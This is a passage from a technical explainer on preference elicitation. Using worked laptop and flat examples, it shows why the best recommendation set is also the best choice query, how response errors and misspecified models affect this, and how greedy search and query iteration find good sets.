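To make the questions differ, Viappiani and Boutilier add the balanced buyer, who ranks the laptops x3, x2, x4, x1. If the three types are equally likely, the best offer without asking is x3, with an expected utility of 0.551. The six pairs compare as follows:

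| Pair | Editor picks | Traveller picks | Balanced buyer picks | EUS | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | x1 | x2 | x2 | 0.683 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| x1, x3 | x1 | x3 | x3 | 0.717 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| x1, x4 | x1 | x4 | x4 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| x2, x3 | x2 | x3 | x3 | 0.584 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| x2, x4 | x2 | x4 | x2 | 0.716 | 0.835 | 0.285 |
| x3, x4 | x3 | x4 | x3 | 0.684 | 0.835 | 0.285 |

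(The printed table in the 2020 paper has 0.841 and 0.828 where this one has 0.848 and 0.835. The laptops' scores give the higher figures, and the ranking is the same.)

The best recommendation set is x1 and x4, and as the theorem implies, no pair is a better question. Three other pairs are equally good questions, because all four separate the editor from the other two types. After asking about any of them, the seller offers x1 to an editor and x4 to anyone else, whether or not he asked about those laptops. The choice of pair matters if the buyer has to take one of the two laptops in it. She can then expect only 0.584 from x2 and x3, compared with 0.848 from x1 and x4.

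The last two pairs in the table are slightly worse questions because they separate the traveller from the other two types. If the buyer is not a traveller, the seller's best offer is x1, which is worth 1 to an editor but only 0.506 to a balanced buyer. The replacement step can improve on these questions, for example by turning x2 and x4 into x1 and x4. Under the original question, a balanced buyer names x2 and gets x1. If the seller shows her x1 and x4 instead, she takes x4, which is worth 0.544 to her, so the EUS of the new pair, 0.848, is higher than the EPU of the old one, 0.835.

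All six questions are equally good when judged by how much they reduce the seller's entropy. Each separates one type from the other two, which lowers the entropy from 1.58 bits to an average of 0.67.

A worse recommendation set can even be a better question. Viappiani and Boutilier give a second example with five products and a buyer whose weight on the first of two features is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One of the ten possible pairs has the lowest EUS, 0.507, but the second-highest EPU, 0.673. The pair with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, 0.674. A seller could therefore find several good questions by other means, but searching for the best recommendation set guarantees a question that no other beats.

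### Other questions with the same number of answers

The seller could also ask about the buyer's job, her budget or the weight she gives to battery life. Cohn, Singh and Durfee proved in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (2014) that no single question with k possible answers has a higher EVOI than the best choice query with k options.

The argument is the replacement step again. Take any question with k answers, and let y1 be the best offer after the first answer, y2 the best offer after the second, and so on. If P(j | w) is the probability that a buyer with weights w gives answer j, then

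EPU(q) = Σ over w of P(w) × (Σ over j of P(j | w) × u(yj; w)) ≤ Σ over w of P(w) × (max over j of u(yj; w))

For each buyer, the inner sum is an average of her utilities for the k offers, and an average is never higher than its largest term. The right-hand side is the EUS of the set y1 to yk, which is no higher than the set's EPU. So the seller can do at least as well by asking the buyer which of the k resulting offers she prefers as by asking the original question.

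For example, the seller would offer x1 if she answered yes to the tripod question and x4 if she answered no. If he instead asks which of those two she prefers, the EVOI rises from 0.1175 to 0.45. The proof requires her to answer the choice query correctly, but the original question doesn't have to be a reliable guide to her preferences.

The result also covers questions about hypothetical products. The seller could ask whether the buyer would rather have x2 or a gamble between a perfect laptop and a useless one, but this question has two answers, so it cannot be more valuable than the best comparison of two real laptops. Viappiani and Boutilier regard this as practically important because behavioural scientists often criticise such questions.

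A question with more answers can still do better. When editors, travellers and balanced buyers are equally likely, the best comparison of two laptops has an EPU of 0.848. Asking the buyer to choose among x1, x3 and x4 reveals her type and has an EPU of 0.851. The difference is small because a balanced buyer likes x4 almost as much as x3. Counting answers is a crude way to compare how hard questions are to answer, since saying whether one owns a tripod may be much easier than comparing two unfamiliar laptops.

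Sometimes the decision maker cannot ask the best choice query. Cohn imagines an estate agent who has promising homes in two neighbourhoods and time to show homes in only one. She cannot ask her client to compare all the homes, but if those in one neighbourhood are near good schools, she can ask whether the client has children. In Cohn's general method, the decision maker first finds the best choice query, ignoring whether she can ask it. From the questions she can ask, she then picks the one that would leave her least uncertain about how the person would have answered the best choice query.

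This method uses only the entropy of the answer to one well-chosen question. A seller who followed it and had only grey laptops would not ask about shades, because the reply would leave him just as unsure whether the buyer prefers x1 or x4. Cohn proves a limit on how much value the substitute question can lose, and the limit depends on how much of this uncertainty remains.

### The same result for minimax regret

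Viappiani and Boutilier prove a corresponding theorem for sellers who have no prior. Without probabilities, sellers cannot average over the answers, so they judge a question by its worst answer. For each possible answer, they find the offer with the smallest maximum regret, and the question's score is the largest of these regrets. The set of k options with the lowest setwise maximum regret is also a choice query with the lowest score among those of size k. The proof uses the same replacement step.

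For the editor and the traveller, minimax regret is 0.5 before the seller asks anything. The buyer's choice from any pair of laptops reveals their type, so every pair scores 0 as a question, but only the pair x1 and x4 also has a setwise maximum regret of 0.

An accurate answer cannot raise minimax regret, because it only removes utility functions from the seller's list. But some answers can lower the expected utility of his best offer. For example, if he is 80% sure that the buyer is an editor and she says no to the tripod question, that expected utility falls from 0.81 to 0.68. Asking has not made him worse off, because his best offer is the same as before and he has only learned that it is less likely to suit her.

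### "No exploration/exploitation tradeoff"

People who learn while they act often face a conflict between exploitation (doing what seems best given what they know) and exploration (doing something else in order to learn). A diner who always orders her favourite dish never finds out whether she would prefer another. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) has the subtitle "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!"

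On some shopping websites, the same list of products serves as both an offer and a question. CritiqueShop, for example, shows a customer a recommended product and several alternatives, and she can click "I like this" under any of them. The site then uses her choice to update its model of her preferences and shows her a new list. But she might also buy the product she picked, or leave. The designers don't know in advance whether a given list will be the last one she sees, so they would seem to need a compromise between products she might buy and products that would reveal more about her preferences.

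The theorem makes this compromise unnecessary when at most one more step remains. Suppose a customer is equally likely to keep the laptop she picks or to let the seller use her choice to make a final offer. With three equally likely types, showing x2 and x3 is worth 0.5 × 0.584 + 0.5 × 0.848 = 0.716. Showing x1 and x4 is worth 0.848 in either case, so it is the best pair whatever the chance that she stops, and the seller can let her decide when she has finished.

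The theorem is narrower than the subtitle suggests, because it covers only one question, followed by one final choice, for a person who picks correctly. If the seller can ask several questions in a row, the best pair for the last question may not be the best one to start with. If the buyer sometimes names the wrong laptop, the best set to show may differ from the best question to ask. The theorem also requires that the seller be able to show every laptop he might want to offer. Suppose x1 is in the warehouse and the buyer will not choose a laptop she has not seen. If she is going to take one of the two laptops on the counter, the best pair is x2 and x4, with an EUS of 0.716. If he can fetch x1 after hearing her answer, x2 and x3 make a better question, because only an editor prefers x2 to x3. That pair has an EPU of 0.848, compared with 0.835 for x2 and x4, so the best pair again depends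 on whether she treats it as an offer or as a question.

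## Mistaken answers and wrong models of the person

The theorem that the best set to show is also the best question assumes that a buyer always names the laptop she prefers. If the seller's response model allows for occasional mistaken answers, a weaker version of the theorem still holds. It is harder to allow for errors in his model of the buyer, such as when his beliefs leave out her real tastes or her tastes change while he is asking about them.

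### A constant rate of error

In the constant-error model, a buyer choosing from k options picks each option other than her favourite with the same small probability β, and her favourite with probability 1 − (k − 1)β. With two laptops, β = 0.1 gives the one-in-ten error rate used earlier.

Suppose the seller puts x1 and x4 on the counter. A buyer of either type takes her favourite with probability 0.9 and gets a utility of 1, or takes the other by mistake and gets 0.05. The expected utility of selection (EUS) falls from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. If the seller instead asks which she prefers, he becomes 90% sure of her type and does best to offer the laptop she named. The expected posterior utility (EPU) is therefore also 0.905, and the expected value of information (EVOI) falls from 0.45 to 0.905 − 0.55 = 0.355.

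Viappiani and Boutilier prove that under constant error, among sets of at most k options, the best recommendation set is also the best choice query. As before, the proof replaces each option with the best offer the seller could make if the buyer picked it. If the seller asks her to choose from the original set, she most often gets the replacement for her favourite option. She does at least as well if he shows her the replacements instead, because she then most often gets the one she likes best.

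The words "at most" are needed because there may be fewer than k replacements, and a buyer who makes mistakes might pick whatever the seller adds to reach k. With β = 0.1, adding x2 to x1 and x4 lowers the EUS from 0.905 to 0.86.

### Errors that depend on the difference in utility

The constant-error model makes a traveller as likely to confuse x1 with x4 as x2 with x3. The logistic model makes costly mistakes rarer. The probability that a buyer with weights w picks x from the set S is

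P(x | S, w) = exp(γ × u(x; w)) / Σ exp(γ × u(y; w))

where the sum is over every option y in S. The precision parameter γ is the sensitivity that the discussion of scale called α. For two options whose utilities differ by z, the probability of a mistake is 1 / (1 + exp(γz)). A buyer errs about 27% of the time when z is 1/γ, and less than 1% of the time when z is 5/γ.

If γ is about 2.31, the buyer still chooses wrongly between x1 and x4 10% of the time, but between x2 and x3 she does so 44% of the time. The EVOI of asking about x1 and x4 remains 0.355, while the EVOI for x2 and x3 drops to 0.03. If the seller has already heard "x1" and is 90% sure that the buyer is an editor, hearing "x2" next raises his confidence to only 92%, and hearing "x3" lowers it to 88%. Under constant error, the same answers would have raised his confidence to 99% or lowered it back to 50%.

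### How much logistic errors can cost

A mistake between two similar options costs little, and a mistake between two very different options is rare. The expected loss from mistakes is therefore greatest somewhere in between. For a pair, it is the utility difference multiplied by the probability of a mistake:

loss(z) = z / (1 + exp(γz))

Writing t for γz turns this into (1/γ) × t / (1 + e^t). Setting the derivative to zero gives

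1 + e^t = t × e^t, or (t − 1) × e^t = 1

The solution is t ≈ 1.2785. Since 1 + e^t equals t × e^t at this point, the loss there is (1/γ) × e^(−t). And since e^(−t) equals t − 1, the largest possible loss is

Δ = (t − 1)/γ ≈ 0.2785/γ

which Viappiani and Boutilier round to 0.279/γ. The buyer makes a mistake about 22% of the time at this point. A seller who is unsure of her type averages the loss over the types, and an average cannot exceed the largest loss, so Δ limits the cost of mistakes for any belief. With γ at 2.31, Δ is 0.12, and the actual loss for x1 and x4 is 0.095. For sets of three, the limit rises to 0.463/γ.

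The same limit applies to the gap between the best recommendation set and the best question. Let Q be the best question with at most k options, T the set of replacements for its options, and S* the best recommendation set of at most k options. Then

EPU(Q) ≤ EUS of T with accurate picks ≤ EUS(T) + Δ ≤ EUS(S*) + Δ ≤ EPU(S*) + Δ

The first inequality is the replacement step, which still works if the buyer picks accurately from T. The second adds the largest loss her mistakes could cause. The last two hold because S* is the best recommendation set and because asking about any set is worth at least as much as recommending it. A seller who asks about S* therefore does at most Δ worse than one who asks the best question.

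Astudillo and colleagues prove a related result with the same constant. Suppose the seller chooses the set that would be best for a buyer who never errs. If the buyer makes logistic errors, the set's EPU is still within Δ of the highest EPU the seller could get from an error-free buyer. He can therefore ignore mistakes when choosing the set, which simplifies the calculation, and allow for them only when he interprets the answer.

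### When the best set is not the best question

The guarantee means little when γ is small, as Viappiani and Boutilier show with an example of five products, a, b, c, d and e. The buyer puts weight w on the first feature and 1 − w on the second, and w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Product | First feature | Second feature | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 |
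| b | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| c | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The best single offer is b. Three of the ten pairs matter most here:

| Pair | EUS, accurate | EPU, accurate | EUS, γ = 1 | EPU, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| a, b | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| c, d | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.502 | 0.570 |

With accurate answers, or with γ at 10, a and d are the best pair both to recommend and to ask about. With γ at 1, the best pair to recommend is a and b, and the best pair to ask about is c and d. The buyer's utilities for c and d can differ by as much as 1, so she is less likely to confuse them and her answer reveals more. But if she picks the wrong one, it is a poor product to leave her with. If she names d, the seller should offer b, and if she names c, he should offer a. Showing her a and b directly works less well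 because she finds them harder to tell apart.

Asking about a and b instead of c and d lowers the EPU by only 0.015, far less than the limit of 0.279. But the best question raises expected utility by only 0.02, from 0.55 to 0.57, so asking about a and b loses three quarters of the possible gain. The limit doesn't help here because it is larger than the value of any question the seller could ask.

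### When the response model is wrong

All these results assume that the seller knows how often the buyer makes mistakes. If he is wrong, even a free question can do harm. Suppose he asks a buyer, who may be an editor or a traveller, whether she prefers x1 or a useless laptop that scores 0 on both features. Both types prefer x1, so an accurate answer would not reveal which type she is. But under the logistic model with γ at 2.31, an editor errs 9% of the time and a traveller 47%, because a traveller barely cares which she gets. Under this model, the seller should offer x4 if she chooses the useless laptop and x1 otherwise, and he calculates an EVOI of 0.156. If real buyers never make this mistake, they will all choose x1 and he will always offer it. That is worth 0.525 on average, less than the 0.55 he could have had without asking.

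Assuming that buyers never err is also risky, because a single mistake then gives the buyer's true type a probability of zero, which no later answer can raise. A positive error rate avoids this, but the usual calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A buyer who has confused the battery column with the speed column will make the same mistake every time. Three such answers, each with an assumed error rate of 10%, make the seller 99.9% sure of the wrong type, and because they agree, he has no reason to suspect a mistake. He can guard against this by asking in different ways, for example by describing a day's use of each laptop instead of listing scores.

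Inconsistent answers are easier to notice but can be hard to explain. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes mistakes by a person with fixed preferences from real changes in her preferences between occasions. Suppose a buyer names x1 on Monday and x4 on Friday. The seller should give both answers less weight if the buyer was careless, but rely on Friday's answer if her job has changed.

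Sellers who pool answers from many customers face a similar ambiguity. If half the customers always prefer x1 and the other half always prefer x4, a logistic model with a single utility function will treat every customer as indifferent between the two. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), such a model stays wrong even with unlimited data. The paper proposes also using response times, because people usually answer faster when they have a strong preference. Quick answers split evenly between x1 and x4 would suggest two groups with opposite tastes.

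### When the belief leaves out the person's real preferences

Suppose a student needs a laptop that will last through a day of lectures. Her utility is the laptop's speed if its battery life is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so she values x1 to x4 at 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05. The seller believes that every buyer is an editor or a traveller and assumes a constant error rate of 10%.

If he asks about x1 and x4, the best pair to ask about under his model, she truthfully says x4. If he keeps asking about that pair, or others much like it, she keeps giving the traveller's answer and he doesn't find out that his model is wrong. After six answers he is almost certain that she is a traveller, and he gives her x4, which she values at 0.05. If he had asked once about each of the six possible pairs, three of her answers would have fitted an editor and three a traveller. He would have stayed at even odds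 and offered x2 or x3, the two laptops she likes best.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in simulations. Simulated people decided whether to accept gambles that each offered one possible gain and one possible loss, and a program estimated their preferences on the assumption that they maximised expected utility. When this was true, choosing at each step the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters worked faster than choosing questions at random. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better, questions chosen this way led to worse predictions of answers to all 200 gambles than random questions did. Questions chosen for their EVOI might do better or worse,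 but they depend on the model in the same way.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) explain in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a wrong model does damage twice, because the program uses it both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. They propose choosing questions that are informative, that resemble the cases the program will have to predict, and whose answers tend to push its estimates against the model's bias. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing questions for information alone. A seller could apply part of the idea by sometimes asking about an ordinary pair of laptops.

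The choice of questions also matters when it is not adaptive. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that a logistic model that cannot fit the data converges to the closest approximation it can make, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Two shops with identical customers could therefore reach different conclusions by asking about different pairs.

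If the answers are improbable under every utility function in the belief, the model of the person may be wrong. For example, a musician might care only about how quiet a laptop is. Laptops x1 to x4 are equally noisy, so if the seller asks her to make ten comparisons among them, her answers are coin tosses. If six fit an editor and four fit a traveller, he becomes 98.8% sure that she is an editor. Yet if his model were right, he would see at least three answers fitting each type only about 7% of the time, compared with 89% for coin tosses. The posterior doesn't show this because it only compares the editor with the traveller, and the editor fits the answers slightly better, though both fit badly.

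The seller can protect himself by treating the error rate as unknown. Suppose he starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. At 50%, the answers reveal nothing. After the same ten answers, he is 97% sure that they reveal nothing and only 51% sure that she is an editor, so he goes back to offering x2. He still does not know that she wants a quiet laptop, but he has reason to ask what else matters to her.

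*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm's software could learn how close to the table a person wanted the cup, but could not represent a preference for keeping it upright. When people pushed the arm to straighten the cup, a method with a fixed error rate wrongly adjusted the preferred distance to the table, and the arm began to oscillate. A method that also estimated how well it could explain each push learned much less from pushes it explained poorly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that this approach reduced unintended learning without hurting performance when the pushes were relevant.

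This method works best when there are few possible explanations. Bobu and colleagues warn that a model with many possible preferences can explain almost any single correction, so it takes a lot of varied input to show that none of them fits all of it. A seller who adds more types of buyer after every surprise will therefore find it harder to notice the next type he has left out.

### Preferences formed during the conversation

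A buyer who has never thought about processors may have no preference for the seller to discover. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. Participants could answer directly, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

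If a buyer has to guess, the usual calculation overvalues her answer. Suppose she is an editor or a traveller but doesn't understand the specifications, so she picks between x1 and x4 at random. A seller who assumes a 10% error rate will offer the one she names, which is worth 0.525 on average, less than the 0.55 from not asking. Letting her say "I don't know" prevents this. Suppose he explains the specifications first, and three quarters of buyers of each type can then answer correctly while the rest say they don't know. The question then has an EVOI of 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.34.

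Saracay and colleagues also built a test in which language models helped simulated shoppers who became aware of their preferences only when a model asked the right question, showed an example or explained a feature. One of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper work them out in a five-turn conversation, the shopper chose the right item from its recommendations only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any product category.

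These simulated shoppers had a target item from the start, so they had preferences but did not know what they were. The study with real people does not establish whether its participants also had unknown preferences or had none. It counted a preference as formed if the participant wrote one down, and did not test whether different examples would have led to a different preference.

If the conversation creates the preference, the seller's prior describes tastes that do not exist yet, and the probability of each taste depends on what he asks. He may notice that people who hear the same questions in a different order end up with different tastes, or that a buyer answers differently a week later. He can reword an important question and ask it again, and give less weight to answers the buyer gave before seeing any examples.

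### Choices that depend on the other options shown

The logistic model implies that the relative chances of picking two options do not depend on what else is in the set. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that it is controversial. Suppose an editor picks x1 over x4 90% of the time, and the seller then shows her x1 alongside x4 in three colours. Each colour has the same one-to-nine odds against x1, so the model predicts that she will pick x1 only 9/12, or 75%, of the time. Adding two colours is unlikely to raise her error rate from 10% to 25%.

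Real choices also depart from the model when adding an option changes how people choose between the others. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a design from a 1982 study by Huber and colleagues for measuring this decoy effect. Some people choose between two comparable products, while others also see a third that is clearly worse than one of the two but not worse than the other in every respect. The effect occurs when seeing the third product makes people more likely to choose the one that clearly beats it. If nobody wants the third product, no fixed ranking of the products can explain a switch between the original two.

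A decoy can do more harm when the seller treats the buyer's choice as evidence than when he lets her keep what she picks. Suppose editors, travellers and balanced buyers are equally likely, and the seller assumes that answers are accurate. Offered x2 and x3, a balanced buyer picks x3, worth 0.552 to her. Now suppose the seller also shows her a laptop that scores 0.45 on battery life and 0.55 on speed. This decoy is worse than x2 on both features but faster than x3, and it tempts her to pick x2, worth 0.548. If she keeps x2, she loses 0.004. But if the seller uses her choice as an answer, he concludes that she is an editor and offers x1, worth 0.506 to her. Without the decoy he would have offered x4, worth 0.544, so she loses 0.038.

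*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) also describes the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when a more extreme option makes it the middle one. If buyers' weights are spread evenly between the two extremes, only about 5% of accurate buyers should pick x2 from a set of x1, x2 and x4. If 30% do, the seller might conclude that many buyers have nearly equal weights. He can check by offering x2 against x1 and then against x4. Someone with nearly equal weights would pick x2 both times, but someone who chose it only as a compromise might not.

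Such effects are hard to correct for because the theories disagree. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) contrasts two theories. In one, people pay more attention to a feature when the options differ widely on it, while in the other, a wide range makes any given difference seem smaller. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that a rule based on adding up an option's scores across its features can produce the decoy effect but not the compromise effect.

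*DeepHalo* (2026) uses a more flexible approach. It gives each option a basic utility, then adds a term for the influence of every other option shown, every pair of other options, and so on. For 20 laptops, the influence of single options alone requires 20 × 19 = 380 terms, so the seller would need a great deal of data. He would also have to decide whether these terms describe how much the buyer will enjoy the laptop or only how likely she is to pick it. She doesn't take a decoy home, so its influence probably should not count towards her utility there. In that case, he can use the extra terms to predict her choice and the basic utilities to value what she gets. The EUS formula allows this, but the proofs for constant and logistic errors no longer apply. A simpler precaution is to leave clearly inferior laptops out of any set he uses as a question.

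### Suggestions that change what people want

Sellers sometimes use such effects on purpose. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* cites research on firms that use decoys and loss leaders (products sold at a loss to attract customers) to direct shoppers' attention. Earlier suggestions can also affect how people judge later ones. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), a $5 item seems cheap next to an $11 item but expensive next to a $1 item.

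If suggestions change the buyer's utility function itself, the seller must decide which version to use. Suppose half his customers are travellers, and a dramatic display of speed tests turns half of those travellers into editors. Three quarters of his customers are now editors. Judged by their new tastes, offering everyone x1 has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7625, well above the 0.55 he could achieve without the display, but judged by the tastes they arrived with, it is worth only 0.525. A program that chose suggestions by their effect on final satisfaction would favour the display, even though the display does nothing to match customers with laptops they already wanted.

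A buyer who learns what a fast processor can do may be glad she found out, so not every such change is manipulation. The seller could hide the display from a random group of customers, compare their choices with those of customers who saw it, and later ask both groups whether they are happy with what they bought. Without a comparison group, the effect also distorts his records. They will show that 75% of customers are editors, so he will offer x1 to people who have never seen the display, half of whom are travellers.

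### How far comparisons and explicit errors help

Viappiani and Boutilier reply that their method asks for comparisons rather than numbers, which people find hard to give, and allows for mistaken answers. They add that helping people discover and construct preferences is an important job for a recommender, but that the recommender still needs a way to find out what those preferences are, however they arose. This defence is reasonable if the preferences settle before the final choice, because the seller can first help the buyer learn what matters to her and then begin the calculation.

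Critics can also set too high a standard. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be exactly right, so researchers should ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate conclusions about what people want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far behaviour can depart from each of several standard models before the conclusions become faulty. In one encouraging test, *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gave a program the wrong general form for a person's utility function. Asking about her preferences before the end of the search still led to better results than only letting her choose among the final options, although the benefit seemed slightly smaller.

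Assuming more errors than people really make can also protect against a wrong model. Sloman and colleagues tested this in a simpler simulation, where they fitted a straight line to curved data. Carefully chosen questions lost their disadvantage when the assumed noise was ten times the true amount. However, the program then learns less from each answer, which is wasteful if the model was right.

But assuming more noise cannot correct for answers that all support the same wrong conclusion. The student who needs a long-lasting battery truthfully prefers x4 to x1 every time. If the seller assumes an error rate of 30% instead of 10%, six of these answers still make him more than 99% sure that she is a traveller, and he gives her x4.

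## Finding a good set among many options, and what tests have found

A seller with four laptops can compare all six pairs by hand. A letting agent with 187 flats has 17,391 pairs to consider, about 1.07 million sets of three and 1.8 billion sets of five. If he asks a client several questions, he also has to repeat the search after every answer, while she waits.

To value a pair as a recommendation, the agent needs only the client's possible utilities for those two flats. To value it as a question, he must update his belief for each of her two possible answers, then score all 187 flats to find the best offer after each. Suppose the agent is choosing a set of k options from n and represents his belief by l possible utility functions. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that finding the best question directly takes a number of steps proportional to n^(k+1) × k × l, while finding the set with the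 highest expected utility of selection (EUS) takes a number proportional to n^k × k × l. For pairs of flats and 50,000 utility functions, that is about 325 billion steps to find the best question directly and 1.7 billion to find the pair with the highest EUS.

The theorem that the best recommendation set is also the best question therefore makes the search 187 times shorter, provided the client answers accurately or has a constant error rate. But the search time still grows steeply with the size of the set. In Viappiani and Boutilier's tests, the shorter search took 2.6 seconds for pairs of flats and 98 seconds for sets of three. Price and Messinger proved that the problem is NP-complete when the size of the set can vary, so no known exact method stays fast as sets get larger.

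### Adding one option at a time

A greedy search starts with the best single option, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the EUS most. With the four laptops and even odds, it starts with x2 or x3. If it starts with x2, adding x3 would give an EUS of 0.6, adding x1 would give 0.75 and adding x4 would give 0.8, so it adds x4. The best pair, x1 and x4, has an EUS of 1, but the search cannot reach it because it never removes its first choice.

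The loss has a limit because an option never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Let G be the expected utility of the best single option and V the EUS of the best pair, and suppose no utility is negative. V cannot exceed the sum of the two members' expected utilities, so one of them is worth at least V/2 alone, and G is at least as high. Adding both members of the best pair to the first choice would raise its value to at least V, so one of them alone must close at least half of the gap between G and V. The greedy pair is therefore worth at least

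G + (V − G)/2 = (V + G)/2 ≥ 3V/4

For the laptops, G is 0.55 and V is 1, so the guaranteed value is 0.775. For sets of k options, the guaranteed share of the best value is 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k. This is 75% for pairs and 70% for sets of three, and it falls towards 63% as k grows.

These percentages depend on where zero is on the utility scale. If the seller added 5 to every utility, the greedy pair would contain the same laptops but be worth 5.8 out of a possible 6, or 97%. The guarantee that the second choice closes at least half of the gap does not depend on the zero. This guarantee also means that, with accurate answers, the greedy pair has at least half the expected value of information (EVOI) of the best question. In the example, its EVOI equals that of the best question, because the buyer's choice between x2 and x4 reveals her type.

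Submodularity also reduces the number of sets the seller has to value. Suppose the shop has a fifth laptop with an expected utility of 0.2. Once the seller has found that x4 adds 0.25 to x2, he can skip the fifth laptop, because it cannot add more to a set than its own expected utility. Viappiani and Boutilier use this shortcut, called lazy evaluation, and report that it often leaves very few sets to value after the first round.

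Mistaken answers weaken the guarantee. Under a constant error rate, adding an option can lower the value of a set. Viappiani and Boutilier's best guarantee in this case is that a randomised version of the search achieves at least 37% of the optimum on average. Under the logistic model, submodularity can fail, and they recommend searching as if answers were accurate. For pairs, this guarantees 75% minus the largest possible loss from mistakes, measured as a share of V. If the laptop buyer confuses x1 and x4 one time in ten, the guarantee is 63%.

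### Repeating the replacement step

Query iteration replaces each option in a set with the best offer the seller could make if the buyer chose that option. It repeats this step, which comes from the theorem's proof, until the EUS stops rising. With the five products a to e and accurate answers, starting from a and c (EUS 0.521) leads to b and c (0.654) and then to a and d (0.674), which has the highest EUS of any pair.

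However, the method can get stuck. If the seller would make the same offer after either answer, the method replaces both options with that one product. Repeating the replacement changes nothing, so he has one product to recommend and no question to ask. For pairs, the only guarantee that holds from every starting point is half of the best EUS, because a single product can be worth only half as much as the best pair.

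Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by starting with the best single option, then drawing a utility function at random from the belief and adding the option with the highest utility under it. If that option is no better under the drawn function than what the set already contains, they draw again. The resulting set is worth more than any single option, and replacement never lowers the EUS when answers are accurate, so the set cannot shrink to one option. A seller can also start from the greedy set. Here that set is x2 and x4, and one step replaces x2 with x1, recovering the 0.2 that the greedy search lost.

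Both methods are much faster than comparing every set. Viappiani and Boutilier measured these times for the 187 flats:

| Method | Steps grow in proportion to | Time for a pair | Time for a set of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the EUS of every set | n^k × k × l | 2.55 s | 97.95 s |
| Greedy search | n × k² × l | 0.06 s | 0.07 s |
| Query iteration | n × k × l in each round | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |

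### Keeping track of the belief

All these methods need a belief that a computer can update. The usual approach is to draw a large sample of utility functions from the prior, weight each one, and update the weights by Bayes' rule after every answer.

Suppose a seller draws four possible buyers, who put 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 of their weight on battery life and the rest on speed. The real buyer says they prefer x1 to x4, and the seller assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. The first two possible buyers would usually give this answer, so the sample weights change from 0.25 each to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The average weight on battery life falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

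After many answers, a few of the sampled utility functions hold nearly all the weight. If each of ten accurate answers ruled out half the sample, only about 49 of 50,000 functions would remain, too few to describe what the seller still doesn't know. Viappiani and Boutilier drew a fresh sample whenever this became a problem, typically every four to eight questions. Each redraw took 30 to 60 seconds, so updating the belief could keep a client waiting far longer than choosing the next question.

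### Simulated clients choosing flats

Viappiani and Boutilier used the 187 flats in a real student rental database, which listed ten features such as price, size and distance from the university. They drew the clients' utility functions at random, gave the program the correct prior, and measured how far its best recommendation fell short of each client's favourite flat.

When clients answered accurately, greedy search did almost as well as comparing every pair, and found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. This is a good result, since even perfect questions could need eight answers to single out one of 187 flats. Query iteration did somewhat worse. When the program showed three flats at a time, listing those with the highest individual expected utilities worked poorly at first but caught up with query iteration in later rounds. This may be because, once little uncertainty about the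 client's preferences remains, there are only a few good flats left to tell apart, and the list contains them.

The versions that use minimax regret also did well. With sets of three, they needed about 35 questions to prove they had found the best flat, but they were usually recommending it after about 25. With sets of five, the figures were 20 and 10.

Logistic errors slowed the search. With sets of three, greedy search needed about 5 rounds when errors were rare and about 12 when they were common. It did worse on a database of 506 Boston homes. When errors were common, it usually found the best home, but in a few runs it settled on a worse one for the rest of the simulation. Query iteration did well in the same test, despite its weaker guarantee. Errors also limited how many flats were worth showing. In one test with frequent errors, the EUS of the greedy set peaked at eight flats and then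 slowly fell as more were added.

In these tests, the fast methods found nearly the same questions as the slow one. The tests don't show whether those questions suit real tenants, because the simulated clients' utility functions had exactly the form used in the program's model, and their error rate was exactly the model's.

### Options that cannot be listed

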